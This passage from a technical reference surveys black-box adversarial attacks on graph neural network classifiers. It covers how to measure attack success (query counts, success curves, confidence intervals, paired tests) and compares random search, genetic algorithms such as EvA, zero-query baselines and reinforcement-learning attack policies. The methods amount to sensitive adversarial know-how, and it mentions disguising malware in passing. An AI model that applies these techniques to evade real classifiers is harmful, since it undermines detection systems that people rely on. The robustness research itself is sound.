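The third row divides all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes this measure as the average runtime, an estimate of how long an optimiser takes to succeed when restarted after each failure. *COCO* (2016), which presents a platform for comparing optimisers, warns that combining different problems in this way makes sense only if they can be treated as random repetitions of one another. Graphs usually can't be treated this way. A malware author who needs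 to disguise one program isn't helped by other programs being easier to disguise. But queries per success is the right measure for an attacker who needs to fool any ten graphs out of thousands.

Published results on images show how large these effects can be. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* compared its attack with two earlier ones, NES and Bandits, at a cap of 20,000 queries. NES fooled the victim on 29.5% of images and Bandits on 38.6%. Bandits averaged 1,877 queries over all its successes but only 520 over the images that NES also fooled, because its extra successes were on harder images that raised its average.

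Comparing attacks only on the targets they all succeeded on is fairer, but it leaves out the harder targets. The median query count also depends on whether failed attacks are included. The published median for Bandits is 459 queries over successful attacks, but it is above 20,000 over all images because fewer than half of the attacks succeeded.

Reporting the whole curve of ASR against queries avoids this problem. For each target, the tester records the query at which the attack first succeeds. The curve starts at zero and rises by 1/m at each success, where m is the number of targets. In the example, A's curve jumps to 60% at query 20 and stays there, while B's jumps from 0% to 90% at query 200. A is therefore the better choice under a limit of 100 queries, and B under a limit of 300.

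A curve also shows when methods had unequal query budgets. Dai and colleagues let their random baseline submit only one modified graph per target. When Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 400 queries, random flipping was a very strong baseline.

A's four failures are best treated as unfinished searches, since the attack might have succeeded with more than 1,000 queries. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They draw a survival curve, which shows the share of patients alive at each time. For an attack, the curve shows the share of targets not yet fooled after each number of queries. A's curve falls to 40% at query 20, and B's falls to 10% at query 200. If all targets have the same query cap, the survival curve is the ASR curve upside down.

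Survival curves become more useful when the caps differ. Suppose five small graphs have a cap of 100 queries and five larger ones a cap of 1,000. The attack fools three small graphs at query 50, reaches the cap on the other two, and fools two large graphs at query 400. After query 50, 7/10 of the targets survive. At query 400, only the five larger graphs are still under attack, and 3/5 of them survive. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the two fractions to get 42% survival, or an ASR of 58%, while a plain count of successes gives 50%.

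The higher figure is valid only if attacks on the two abandoned graphs would have fared like those still running. This is doubtful when the cap depends on graph size, and giving every target the same cap is simpler.

A failure is final if the attack has tried every graph within the edge budget without success, because the target is then robust under those rules and more queries can't help. An attack may also stop before the query cap because its method has run out of steps. That target should stay in the denominator as a failure up to the cap. Otherwise, stopping early could raise an attack's estimated ASR.

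### Three published conventions

Mu and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all report queries, but their numbers measure different things.

| | Mu and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query measure | Average over all targets, failures included | ASR curve against queries divided by n² | ASR after a fixed number, 50 by default |
| Typical limit per target | About 1,600 to 1,800 used on average | 40 per allowed flip, at most 20,000 | 50 |
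| After the first success | Continues, to reduce the number of flips | Stops | Continues to the limit |

Mu and colleagues' average query count includes failed attacks. It also includes queries made after an attack has succeeded, because their method keeps querying to undo unnecessary flips. An attack that stops at its first success will appear to use fewer queries, even if it needs just as many to reach that success.

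Wan and colleagues divide the number of queries by n², where n is the number of nodes, because larger graphs have more node pairs to search. A value of 0.5 means roughly one query per node pair. This is useful for judging how efficiently an attack searches, but it hides the raw number of queries, which matters when an interface charges per query. A value of 0.1 corresponds to about 17 queries on an average IMDB-M graph, 153 on PROTEINS and 555 on COLLAB. Readers cannot recover the raw counts from a curve because each curve combines graphs of different sizes.

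The query cap also grows with graph size. Under an edge budget of 0.03n², where n is the number of nodes, the cap is 120 queries for a 10-node graph and 12,000 for a 100-node graph. For the sparse graphs of REDDIT-MULTI-5K, Wan and colleagues instead set the edge budget at 3% of the edges, about 17 flips on an average graph.

Wang and colleagues' fixed query limit is the easiest to interpret, and they also plot ASR for other limits. Their algorithm, as written, returns the last set of flips it tried, even if an earlier set succeeded, so ASR could be lower at 50 queries than at 40. Anyone rerunning the attack can avoid this by recording the first success within the edge budget.

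The three studies' query counts overlap little when expressed in units of n². By this reference's own calculation from average graph sizes, 50 queries on Wang and colleagues' image graphs equal 0.004 to 0.01, Wan and colleagues' searches can use up to 1.2, and Mu and colleagues' averages range from 2.0 to 4.6. An attack that ranks first in one of these ranges might not rank first in another.

### How precise is a success rate?

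Mu and colleagues report an ASR of 82% on the 77 IMDB targets and 92% on the 304 COIL targets. If the targets are a random sample from the graphs of interest, the usual 95% interval for an ASR of p on m targets is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m).

For IMDB this gives 82% ± 9 points, and for COIL 92% ± 3 points. Narrowing the IMDB interval to ±3 points would take about 630 targets. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For ten successes out of ten, it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which is better for small samples, runs from 72% to 100% in that case.

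Running the attack again with new random seeds doesn't replace more targets. Mu and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, which makes 770 attacks on IMDB. Treating these as 770 independent results would shrink the interval to ±2.7 points. But if each graph gives the same result every time, the repeats add no information and the interval is still ±9. In general, if target i falls to the attack with probability pᵢ over random seeds, and the tester uses R seeds, the variance of the measured ASR is

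(variance of pᵢ between targets)/m + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(mR).

More seeds reduce only the second term. The first depends on which targets happened to be in the sample.

Language model evaluations have the same problem when a model answers the same question repeatedly. *evalci* (2026) reports that standard errors that account for the repetition can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these clustered standard errors. For attacks, the simple method is to average each target's results over the seeds, then calculate the standard error from the m averages. Resampling also works if it keeps all the results for a target together, just as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions.

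Results also vary with the victim's training. Over three trials on PROTEINS, Wan and colleagues' GIN had a clean accuracy of 70.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. After random flipping, its accuracy was 23.2%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Testing several trained victims is therefore necessary to support a claim about GINs in general, though not a claim about one trained classifier.

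The number after a "±" sign may be a standard deviation between runs, a standard error or a 95% interval, and its units are sometimes unclear. Ngo and colleagues report an ASR of 13.20 ± 0.04 for their simplest attack on a GCN on Cora. Each run has 50 targets, so its ASR is a multiple of 2%, and such values can't average 13.20% with a spread of only 0.04 points. The 0.04 must therefore be a fraction, meaning 4 points.

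### Comparing two attacks on the same targets

Overlapping intervals don't show whether one attack is better than another. If both attacks are run on the same targets, a paired test is more sensitive because it removes variation in how hard the targets are. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 targets and attack B succeeds on 70, as follows.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 55 | 5 |
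| A fails | 15 | 25 |

If the two attacks' results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 10 points ± 13, which could easily be chance. The paired analysis uses the 20 targets on which the attacks disagree. If the attacks were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these targets, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would be 4.1%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The paired interval for the difference is 10 points ± 8.5.

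How much it helps to pair two attacks' results by target depends on how often the attacks agree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing results and averaging over repeated runs can reveal differences between language models several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. With several seeds per target, the tester can subtract attack A's average from attack B's on each target and calculate the standard error of those differences.

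In the earlier ten-target example, ASRs of 60% for A and 90% for B are weak evidence that B is better. Even if B fooled every target that A did, they would disagree on only three. If the two attacks were equally effective, all three disagreements would favor the same attack a quarter of the time. At least six disagreements, all in the same direction, are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

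Published comparisons need the same caution. Against a GIN on image graphs, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 60% for their own attack and less than 53% for the learned attack of Dai and colleagues. With 100 targets, the interval around 60% is about ±10 points. Thirty repeated runs would narrow it substantially only if they used different targets. A paired test might well show a real difference, but it requires the results for each target.

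A tester should choose in advance which query counts to test, for example 100 and 1,000, because testing only the point where the two curves are furthest apart would exaggerate the evidence. Comparing many attacks also exaggerates it unless the tester corrects for the number of comparisons. *evalci* reanalysed a public ranking of language models with such a correction and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

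### Why flips belong in the same table

An attack can trade flips, queries and success against one another, so reporting only two of the three may give the wrong impression. On COIL, the initial search of Mu and colleagues reaches an ASR of 89% with 175 queries per target, and the whole attack reaches 92% with 1,622. Most of the extra queries went into reducing the average number of flips, which fell from 8.88 to 4.33.

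Wan and colleagues compared their attack with a random search that commits to one change at a time, using graphs made from handwritten digits. Both eventually reached an ASR of 100%, so the ASR alone doesn't distinguish the two. But their attack got there about twice as fast and rewired an average of 1.84 edges per success, compared with 2.54 for the random search.

A large edge budget can hide such differences. The table shows the same two attacks against a GCN on PROTEINS. The ASRs and average flips were calculated for this report from the published accuracies and graph sizes.

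| Edge budget | Flips on an average graph | ASR, Wan and colleagues | ASR, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n² | 46 | 85% | 86% |
| 0.003n² | 5 | 63% | 55% |
| 0.001n² | 2 | 27% | 16% |

The attacks perform equally well with 46 flips, but the first performs much better with 2. The smaller edge budget may not be the only reason, because Wan and colleagues normally tie the query budget to it. On an average graph, the query budget also falls, from about 1,800 queries to about 60. Separating the two effects would require varying one budget while holding the other fixed.

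Mu and colleagues average the number of flips over successful attacks only, which has the same weakness as averaging queries that way. An attack that fools only the easiest graphs will seem to need few flips. The comparison should use targets that both attacks fooled, and should also report each attack's ASR.

Results for individual targets would also help to resolve inconsistencies. For NCI1, Mu and colleagues give an average of 7.16 flips in one comparison, but about 14 in their separate count of additions and deletions. A file with one row per target and seed is enough to calculate all these rates, averages and curves. Each row needs:

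- the target's numbers of nodes and edges, and the random seed
- the query at which the attack first succeeded and the number of flips it had made, or the query at which it stopped and the reason
- any later query at which the attack found a misclassified graph with fewer flips, and that number of flips
- the total number of queries on the target, with training and tuning queries listed once for the whole attack

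## Random and evolutionary search

The simplest black-box attack flips a random set of edges and submits the modified graph. If the predicted class doesn't change, the attacker draws another set. This attack doesn't need scores, so it also works with label-only access, where Mu and colleagues use a random baseline. Any attack that does no better than random search with the same number of queries has gained no advantage from using the model's outputs.

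For a single target, the success rate is easy to work out. If a share p of the allowed flip sets succeeds, each try fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that at least one of q independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^q.

The table gives the result for several values of p, calculated for this reference.

| Share of flip sets that succeed | 1 try | 50 tries | 400 tries | 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
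| 10% | 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 18% |

If 1% of random flip sets succeed (p = 1%), one try almost always fails and 400 tries almost always succeed. Comparing attacks on such targets at 400 queries therefore reveals little, and any advantage of a more elaborate attack has to be shown on targets where successful flip sets are rarer.

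The ASR over many targets is the average of this formula over their values of p, which the tester doesn't know. If p is 1% for half the targets and 0.01% for the rest, random search reaches an ASR of 51% at 400 queries and only 59% at 2,000. None of the remaining targets is robust, even though the curve looks as if it has levelled off.

How the attacker draws the flips also matters. On an average NCI1 molecule, only about 7% of node pairs have an edge, so a uniform draw consists almost entirely of additions. On an average IMDB graph, about half the pairs have an edge, so a uniform draw contains roughly equal numbers of additions and deletions. Anyone who reports a random baseline should state how they draw pairs and whether every set of flips uses the full edge budget.

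### One try against a thousand

Dai and colleagues compared several attacks, including random flips and a genetic algorithm, but gave the random attack only one try per target. They don't state its query count. Their tables list it under restricted access, where the attacker gets no predictions for the target. They used the classifier's prediction only to score the result, so the attack itself used no queries. The genetic algorithm had about 1,000 queries, from a population of 100 over 10 rounds.

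On random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, a victim with five rounds of message passing had a clean accuracy of 97.9%. Random flips reduced it to 85.7% (an ASR of 12%) and the genetic algorithm to 42.5% (57%). Random flips had one try per target and the genetic algorithm had a thousand, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from evolution. If each random try had a 12% chance of success on every target, seven tries would be enough to pass 57%. But random flips might instead always succeed on 12% of the graphs and never on the others, in which case more tries would not help. One try per target can't distinguish these cases because the average is 12% in both.

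Their node experiments allow a better estimate because they include an exhaustive search. The attacker could delete one edge within two hops of the target. On Cora, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.5% with one random deletion and to 70.7% under the exhaustive search. About 13% of the correctly classified documents were therefore vulnerable to at least one deletion, and a random deletion succeeded on about 3%. By this reference's calculation, roughly a quarter of the allowed deletions succeed on an average vulnerable document. If that share were the same for every vulnerable document, ten random tries would fool the classifier on 94% of them. The genetic algorithm succeeded on about 95%, with up to 1,000 queries each.

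The equal shares are an assumption, and documents with many nearby edges probably need more tries. Still, the published gap between random and guided search in these experiments could be due mostly to the difference in the number of queries they used. Later results also suggest this. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, random flipping with repeated tries overturned 73% of a GCN's correct predictions on PROTEINS.

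### Attacks that make no queries

An attacker without queries can do better than a blind guess. Ngo and colleagues propose a baseline for node classifiers called L1D-RND, which uses only the graph and its features. For each flip it chooses at random between adding and deleting:

- To add an edge, it samples some of the nodes that aren't neighbours of the target and connects the target to the one with the highest degree.
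- To delete an edge, it samples some of the target's original neighbours and cuts off the one with the highest influence score. The score is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and everything joined to it.

Sampling first keeps the attack from choosing the same hub every time.

L1D-RND is weak on ordinary citation graphs. With one flip against a GCN, it fooled 13.2% of the targets on Cora, 15.2% on Citeseer and 10.9% on PubMed, a larger citation graph. The best of the six other attacks reached 32.1%, 34.5% and 35.9%. L1D-RND did much better on two graphs of Wikipedia pages, where neighbours usually belong to different classes, with an average rank of 2.33 among the seven attacks.

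It also did well against defended classifiers, with the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings on the citation graphs. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the defences are designed for optimised attacks and generalise badly to simple ones. Another possible reason is that the other attacks take their gradients from an undefended surrogate, and so may exploit weaknesses that the defended model doesn't have. But attacking the defended model directly made only a marginal difference for PR-BCD, so this can't be the whole explanation.

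None of the seven attacks queries the victim, so an attacker who has the training data and can fit a surrogate can reach an ASR of about 32% on Cora without any queries. L1D-RND needs neither the training data nor a surrogate, and it attacked 50 targets on Cora in 0.17 seconds, compared with 159 seconds for PR-BCD. It also beat completely random flips in 84% of the settings tested, by about 5 points on average. In an ablation, versions that only added edges or only deleted them both beat random flips, and the additions-only version was often the strongest.

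L1D-RND needs a target node, so a whole-graph attack can't use it directly. An adapted version could add edges between high-degree nodes. In the four-node path, joining nodes of degrees a and b raises the sum of squared degrees by 2(a + b) + 2, so this rule picks 1–3 or 2–4 and succeeds on the first flip. A random flip succeeds one time in three. The rule would fail if the correct class were B, since adding edges would only increase the classifier's confidence in B. It would need testing on real victim classifiers, but it is easy to include.

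*Blackknife* presents a much stronger zero-query attack for graphs with several types of node and edge. The attacker sees only the targets' edges and true labels, and the features of nearby and candidate nodes. The targets are a tenth of the nodes of the attacked type, and the attack uses this information to train one surrogate model for all of them. It then gives each possible edge deletion and addition a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights using the surrogate's gradient, and converts the highest-weighted changes into rewirings.

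With three rewirings per target, this attack fooled between 54% and 84% of the targets, depending on the dataset and victim. Against one victim, a transformer for such graphs, it beat random rewiring by 53 percentage points on the ACM dataset, 28 on DBLP and 24 on IMDB. (ACM and DBLP describe publications, and this IMDB is a graph of films, actors and directors, unrelated to the graph-classification dataset of the same name.) Subtracting those margins from the attack's success rates gives about 32%, 41% and 39% for random rewiring. The learned attack of Dai and colleagues, which does query its victim, reached only 10%, 48% and 19% in the same paper. A query-based baseline that loses to random rewiring on two of three datasets is probably badly matched to the task, so beating it by a wide margin shows little, and the comparison with random rewiring is more informative.

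The surrogate needs many labelled targets in one graph. An attacker with a single graph and no training data, as in the example rules above, couldn't train it.

*PEANUT* describes an attack that adds nodes instead of flipping edges. The attacker queries the victim model once, on the unmodified graph, to get its node representations, which requires more than score access. The attack then uses the representations' main direction of variation to decide how strongly to connect the new nodes to each existing one. Under this reference's definition, which counts only queries on modified graphs, the attack uses zero queries.

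On a plot of attack success rate (ASR) against queries, a zero-query attack is a horizontal line. The plot should include this line for the best zero-query attack that the access rules allow. A query-based attack can submit that attack's guess as its first query, so that its curve never falls below the line from then on.

### How flip sets evolve

Evolutionary search uses the victim model's outputs to choose which edges to flip next. It keeps a population of sets of edge flips and repeatedly replaces the worst sets with variations on the best.

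We can follow one round by hand with the classifier that sums squared degrees. Take a path on six nodes, 1–2–3–4–5–6, which has a total of 18. Suppose the classifier switches from A to B at 37, so the margin is 37 minus the total and starts at 19. The attacker may flip two pairs and begins with a population of four flip sets, submitting each one:

| Flip set | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2–4, delete 1–2 | 22 | 15 |
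| Delete 5–6, add 2–5 | 22 | 15 |
| Add 1–6, delete 3–4 | 18 | 19 |
| Delete 2–3, delete 3–4 | 8 | 29 |

A candidate's fitness measures how good it is, and here it is the margin. **Selection** keeps the candidates with the best fitness, here the first two rows. **Crossover** combines them. Taking the first flip from the first row and the second flip from the second row gives "add 2–4, add 2–5", with a total of 40 and a margin of −3, so the attack succeeds. **Mutation** makes a small random change to one candidate. Changing "delete 1–2" in the first row to "add 1–4" gives a total of 38 and a margin of −1, which also succeeds. If neither new candidate had succeeded, both would have joined the population for another round.

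We chose the starting sets so that the search would succeed. Of the 105 possible sets of two flips, 11 succeed, so five random tries would have a 43% chance of success. Evolutionary search helps more when successful sets are much rarer and when good sets share parts that remain useful in combination. It also needs a fitness function that distinguishes between failures. If the victim returned only the label "A" for all four starting sets, selection would have no basis for choosing among them.

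GeneticAlg, the genetic algorithm of Dai and colleagues, follows the same steps with modified graphs as its candidates. Its fitness is the victim's loss, so it needs score access. In crossover, the child keeps the edges that both parents have, plus a random selection of those that only one has. This can change the number of flips. If each parent has three flips and they share none, the child can have from zero to six, so the attack must reject or repair children that exceed the budget. Mutation moves one end of a flipped pair to another node.

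The table shows the victim's accuracy in the whole-graph experiments, where the task was to count connected components. The victim had five rounds of message passing.

| Nodes per graph | No attack | One random try | Gradient attack | GeneticAlg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| 40–50 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 75.5% | 42.5% |
| 90–100 | 98.2% | 82.8% | 68.1% | 61.1% |

GeneticAlg was the strongest attack for every graph size and number of rounds tested, beating even a gradient attack with full access to the weights. Dai and colleagues suggest that the readout weakened the gradient attack, because it passes the gradient back to every node and leaves most pairs of nodes with similar values. Against classifiers of single nodes, which have no readout, the gradient attack did about as well as GeneticAlg.

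A thousand queries per target is still a lot for an attacker who pays for each one. Wan and colleagues consider the algorithm query-inefficient and use an adapted version only to search their own surrogate.

### EvA

Genetic search received little attention for some years after 2018, while gradient attacks improved. Akhondzadeh and colleagues returned to it in 2025 with EvA, an attack on node classifiers. EvA usually tries to make the classifier mislabel as many nodes as possible in one large graph, rather than a single target node. The attacked nodes share one edge budget, set as a fraction of the edges at those nodes.

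EvA numbers the node pairs in an n-node graph from 1 to n(n−1)/2 and stores each candidate as a list of the pairs to flip. A candidate allowed 75 flips is therefore a list of 75 numbers. Storing a zero or one for every pair instead would take 3.9 million entries per candidate on Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers.

The list also keeps candidates within the edge budget automatically. Crossover cuts two lists at the same points and joins alternate pieces, so the child has the same length as its parents. A pair number that appears twice counts as one flip, so the candidate uses less of its budget.

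EvA uses the victim's accuracy on the attacked nodes as its fitness measure. The earlier choice was cross-entropy, which for each node is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy keeps rising as that probability falls, even after the node is misclassified. Lowering a misclassified node's correct-class probability from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6 to the loss, while lowering another node's from 0.6 to 0.4, which changes its class if there are only two, adds just 0.4. A search that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore waste flips on nodes that are already misclassified.

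Mutation replaces a random pair number with another. In EvA, the new pair must include at least one attacked node, because flips elsewhere are less likely to matter. If a tenth of the nodes on Cora-ML are under attack, this cuts the number of candidate pairs from 3.9 million to about 750,000. Once a node is misclassified, it no longer counts as the required attacked node, though it can still be the other end of the edge.

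In an ablation on Cora-ML, changing the fitness function from cross-entropy to accuracy strengthened the attack more than the new mutation did. With a 5% budget, a search using cross-entropy and unrestricted mutation lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 78.9%. The new mutation alone lowered it to 72.5%, accuracy as fitness alone to 54.0%, and both together to 53.0%. The mutation contributed more with a 10% budget, where adding it to accuracy as fitness lowered the GCN's accuracy from 48.3% to 42.0%.

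For large graphs, EvA splits the attacked nodes into groups. It attacks one group with a share of the budget, keeps the resulting flips, and moves on to the next. This makes each search far smaller but rules out some combinations of flips. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, with a budget of 5%, splitting lowered the GCN's accuracy to 51.6%, compared with 65.2% when EvA attacked all the nodes at once, but splitting didn't help on Cora-ML.

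When degree increases are capped, EvA repairs each candidate by dropping flips until it meets the cap. It preferentially keeps the flips that appear most often in the current population, because a flip shared by many good candidates is probably useful. On Cora-ML, with a 10% budget and degrees limited to 1.5 times their original value, this version reduced accuracy to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% for the corresponding gradient attack.

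The list of pair numbers and the repair step carry over to whole-graph classifiers, but the rest does not. Restricting mutation to attacked nodes excludes nothing, because every node contributes to the readout, and there are no groups to split, because there is only one prediction. Accuracy also fails as a fitness function, since on a single target it is either 0 or 1 and all unsuccessful candidates get the same score. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that genetic search is then practically equivalent to random search.

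When EvA attacks a single node, it uses the margin, passed through a function that flattens large values. This requires the classifier's scores, as does attacking one whole graph. To lower accuracy over many nodes, EvA needs only their predicted and true classes.

### Against a gradient attack

The main competing attack in these experiments was projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which has full access to the victim model's weights. PR-BCD allows partial flips, each with a weight from 0 to 1. At each step, it computes gradients for a random block of node pairs, to avoid storing one for every pair, and moves their flip weights in the direction that increases the loss. It then scales the flip weights back to fit the edge budget. At the end, it draws actual flips, using these weights as probabilities.

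The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML under both attacks and a reimplementation of GeneticAlg. The clean accuracy was 81.1%.

| Edge budget | EvA | PR-BCD | GeneticAlg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| 2% | 69.0% | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| 5% | 53.0% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 35.4% | 47.2% | 63.3% |

The GeneticAlg figures match the ablation results for cross-entropy with EvA's new mutation, apart from rounding. The original mutation might have done worse, so the table may understate progress since 2018.

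EvA's lead averaged about 11 points but varied widely. On a graph of computer products sold on Amazon, it was 4.3 points with a 1% budget and 1.9 with 10%. On the large citation graph with a 1% budget, PR-BCD was slightly ahead when EvA attacked all the nodes at once, reducing accuracy to 66.3% compared with EvA's 66.9%.

EvA evaluated far more graphs than PR-BCD, which computed a gradient at each of 500 steps and then took 100 more steps to finish. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in their results, because PR-BCD barely improved when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave it more steps and blocks of up to 4 million node pairs. EvA kept improving with larger populations and more generations.

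The experiments on single nodes are closer to a test of a whole-graph classifier. Both attacks could flip up to ten edges per node. PR-BCD did better with one flip, and EvA did better with two or more. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes even with ten flips, while EvA failed on 2. This suggests that the gradient is a good guide to individual flips but a worse guide to combinations.

### Why the gradient misleads

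The four-node path shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier now predicts B only for totals between 17 and 25, and A otherwise. The margin becomes |total − 21| − 4. It is still 7 for the original path and still −1 after adding either edge 1–3 or edge 2–4.

At the original graph, the total still has a slope of 6 for either of those edges and 4 for the edge 1–4. The margin falls at the same rates. The table compares the margin predicted from these slopes with the true margin.

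| Edges added | Predicted margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | −5 | 1 |
| 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4 | −9 | 11 |

Flipping one edge succeeds and flipping two fails, the opposite of what the gradient predicts. The gradient predicts the most decisive success for flipping all three, but the total overshoots to 36 and the margin ends up higher than it started. A real network can easily have a margin of this shape, because two units in its last layer are enough to compute an absolute value.

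Partial flips don't solve the problem. Giving both 1–3 and 2–4 a weight of 0.74 brings the total to 21 and the margin to −4, the lowest possible, but each edge in a real graph must be either present or absent. Rounding both weights up to 1 makes the attack fail. Drawing each edge with a probability of 0.74 gives both edges 54% of the time, which also fails, although repeated draws would soon produce just one of them and succeed.

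Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for such cases in a two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. They took a node, sampled two possible flips at it, and calculated the loss as each flip went from absent to complete. In some cases, the gradient indicated that a single flip would lower the loss, but the complete flip raised it. In others, each flip alone moved the loss in one direction, but both together moved it in the other. They found several cases of both kinds for every node, with both cross-entropy and the margin-based loss.

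They don't report what share of all flips behaves like this, and they chose flips that meet at one node, where interactions are most likely. The experiment shows that misleading gradients are easy to find, but not how often they spoil an attack. PR-BCD recalculates the gradient at every step, so it can correct some of these errors. The nodes on which PR-BCD failed and EvA succeeded are more direct evidence of the harm misleading gradients do to the attack.

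### Half a million queries

EvA, which isn't designed to save queries, evaluates about 512,000 modified graphs per attack with its default population of 1,024 and 500 generations. That is 256 times a query budget of 2,000 and more than 10,000 times a budget of 50. Reusing stored answers for candidates that survive unchanged would avoid some of these queries, but the total would still far exceed both budgets.

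When the attack targets many nodes at once, each submission returns an answer for every attacked node. The 512,000 submissions average about 1,800 for each of the 281 test nodes of Cora-ML, but this average understates how many answers each node's attack uses, since it benefits from all 512,000. In the single-node experiments, every submission serves only one node. The attack starts with a budget of one flip and allows another each time it fails, so a node that withstands all ten rounds could require 5.1 million submissions at the default settings.

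Evolutionary search can still be practical when the tester runs the victim model locally. EvA can combine a whole population into one large disconnected graph and evaluate it in a single forward pass, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. The tester can then use a long search to check whether an attack with a smaller query budget failed because the target is robust or because the attack ran out of queries.

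EvA's default settings don't suit a tight query budget. With 50 queries, it wouldn't finish evaluating its first population, which it draws at random, so it would amount to random search. With 2,000, it wouldn't finish its second. A population of 20 would allow 100 generations, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that performance depends more on a large population than on many generations, because a small population loses its variety. They leave a version that uses fewer queries to future work. GeneticAlg's 100 candidates and 10 rounds take 1,000 queries, which would fit within a budget of 2,000, and a tester who includes it should give random search the same 1,000 tries.

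## Attack policies learned by reinforcement learning

A genetic algorithm starts from scratch on every target, so what it learns about the victim on one graph doesn't help on the next. RL-S2V, the main attack that Dai and colleagues proposed, stores this experience in a neural network called a policy, which takes a graph and chooses which edge to flip. The attacker trains the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and can then use it on graphs that were not used in training. Training needs only the victim's predicted labels.

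### Flipping edges as a game

An attack with an edge budget of m can be treated as an episode of m steps. The state is the graph as modified so far, together with the target node if the victim classifies nodes. Each action flips one node pair. After the last flip, the attacker submits the modified graph to the victim. The policy gets a reward of +1 if the victim misclassifies the graph or target node and −1 if not, while all earlier flips earn 0. If fewer than m flips are enough, the policy can use the remaining flips on dummy edges. An attacker with score access can instead use the victim's loss as the final reward, which distinguishes near misses from clear failures.

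Because only the finished graph goes to the victim, one complete game costs one query, however many flips it contains. The drawback is that a single +1 or −1 doesn't reveal which flips helped. RL-S2V deals with this through Q-learning. The function Q(s, a) estimates the final reward if the attacker takes action a in state s and then makes the best possible choices. If s′ is the next state and r the immediate reward, the correct values satisfy

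Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Training adjusts the network to bring the two sides closer together, so the result of the last flip gradually affects the values of earlier ones. The trained policy takes the action with the highest value. Dai and colleagues also tried an actor-critic method, which trains separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, but found Q-learning more stable.

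Suppose the classifier that sums squared degrees now switches from A to B at 25. The target is a star with node 1 joined to nodes 2, 3 and 4. Its total is 12, and the attacker has two flips. Adding 2–3 raises the total only to 18, but adding either of the two edges still missing then raises it to 26. Adding 2–3 first therefore has a value of +1, although its immediate reward is 0. Deleting 1–2 first has a value of −1, because the graph can then have at most three edges after the second flip, and no such graph has a total above 12.

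### Choosing one end at a time

Scoring all n(n−1)/2 node pairs before every flip is expensive. RL-S2V chooses one end of the pair and then the other, using two linked functions:

Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

Q₂(s, u, v) = r + max over u′ of Q₁(s′, u′)

Q₁ gives the value of choosing node u first, assuming the best partner for it. Q₂ gives the value of then choosing v, which completes the flip and leads to the graph s′. For the last flip, Q₂ is the final reward. In the star, choosing node 2 and then node 3 is worth +1, so Q₁ is +1 for node 2. Every pair that includes node 1 already has an edge, so choosing node 1 can only lead to a deletion, and its Q₁ is −1. The policy therefore starts with one of the outer nodes and joins it to another.

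Each flip now takes n scores for the first node and n−1 for the second. A 100-node graph therefore needs 199 scores instead of 4,950, although the four-node star needs 7 instead of 6. Fewer scores mean less computation for the attacker, but not fewer queries. The drawback is that an error in Q₁ can rule out every flip at a node before Q₂ has scored any of them.

Both functions use structure2vec, a GNN whose readout adds the node vectors into a graph vector. A small network then scores each node from its own vector and the graph vector. These calculations don't depend on the number or order of the nodes, so the same weights work on any graph. Dai and colleagues trained one policy to maximize the total reward over all the training graphs, rather than a separate policy for each target. The policy chooses the flips for a new graph using only its own network, so the attacker needs to query the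 classifier at most once, to check whether the attack worked.

This can only succeed if the victim makes similar mistakes on many graphs. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extreme case. Its victim is a GNN that looks for errors in a quantum computer's measurements, and the attacker flips measurement bits instead of edges. After 4,000 training games, the policy fooled the victim on 91.2% of 9,206 new samples, with an average of 1.02 flips per success. The overwhelming majority of its flips were to the same bit, a weakness that a tester could have found by trying each bit in turn. But separate graphs have no shared numbering, so a policy for edge flips has to recognise a weak point from the structure around it.

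### Practising on one set, attacking another

In the whole-graph experiments, the victim counted the connected components of random graphs, and the attacker could not change the true count. Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three components. They trained the policy by querying the victim on a first test set of 1,500 graphs, then applied it without queries to a second set of 150. The table gives the accuracy of the shallowest and deepest victims, which had two and five rounds of message passing.

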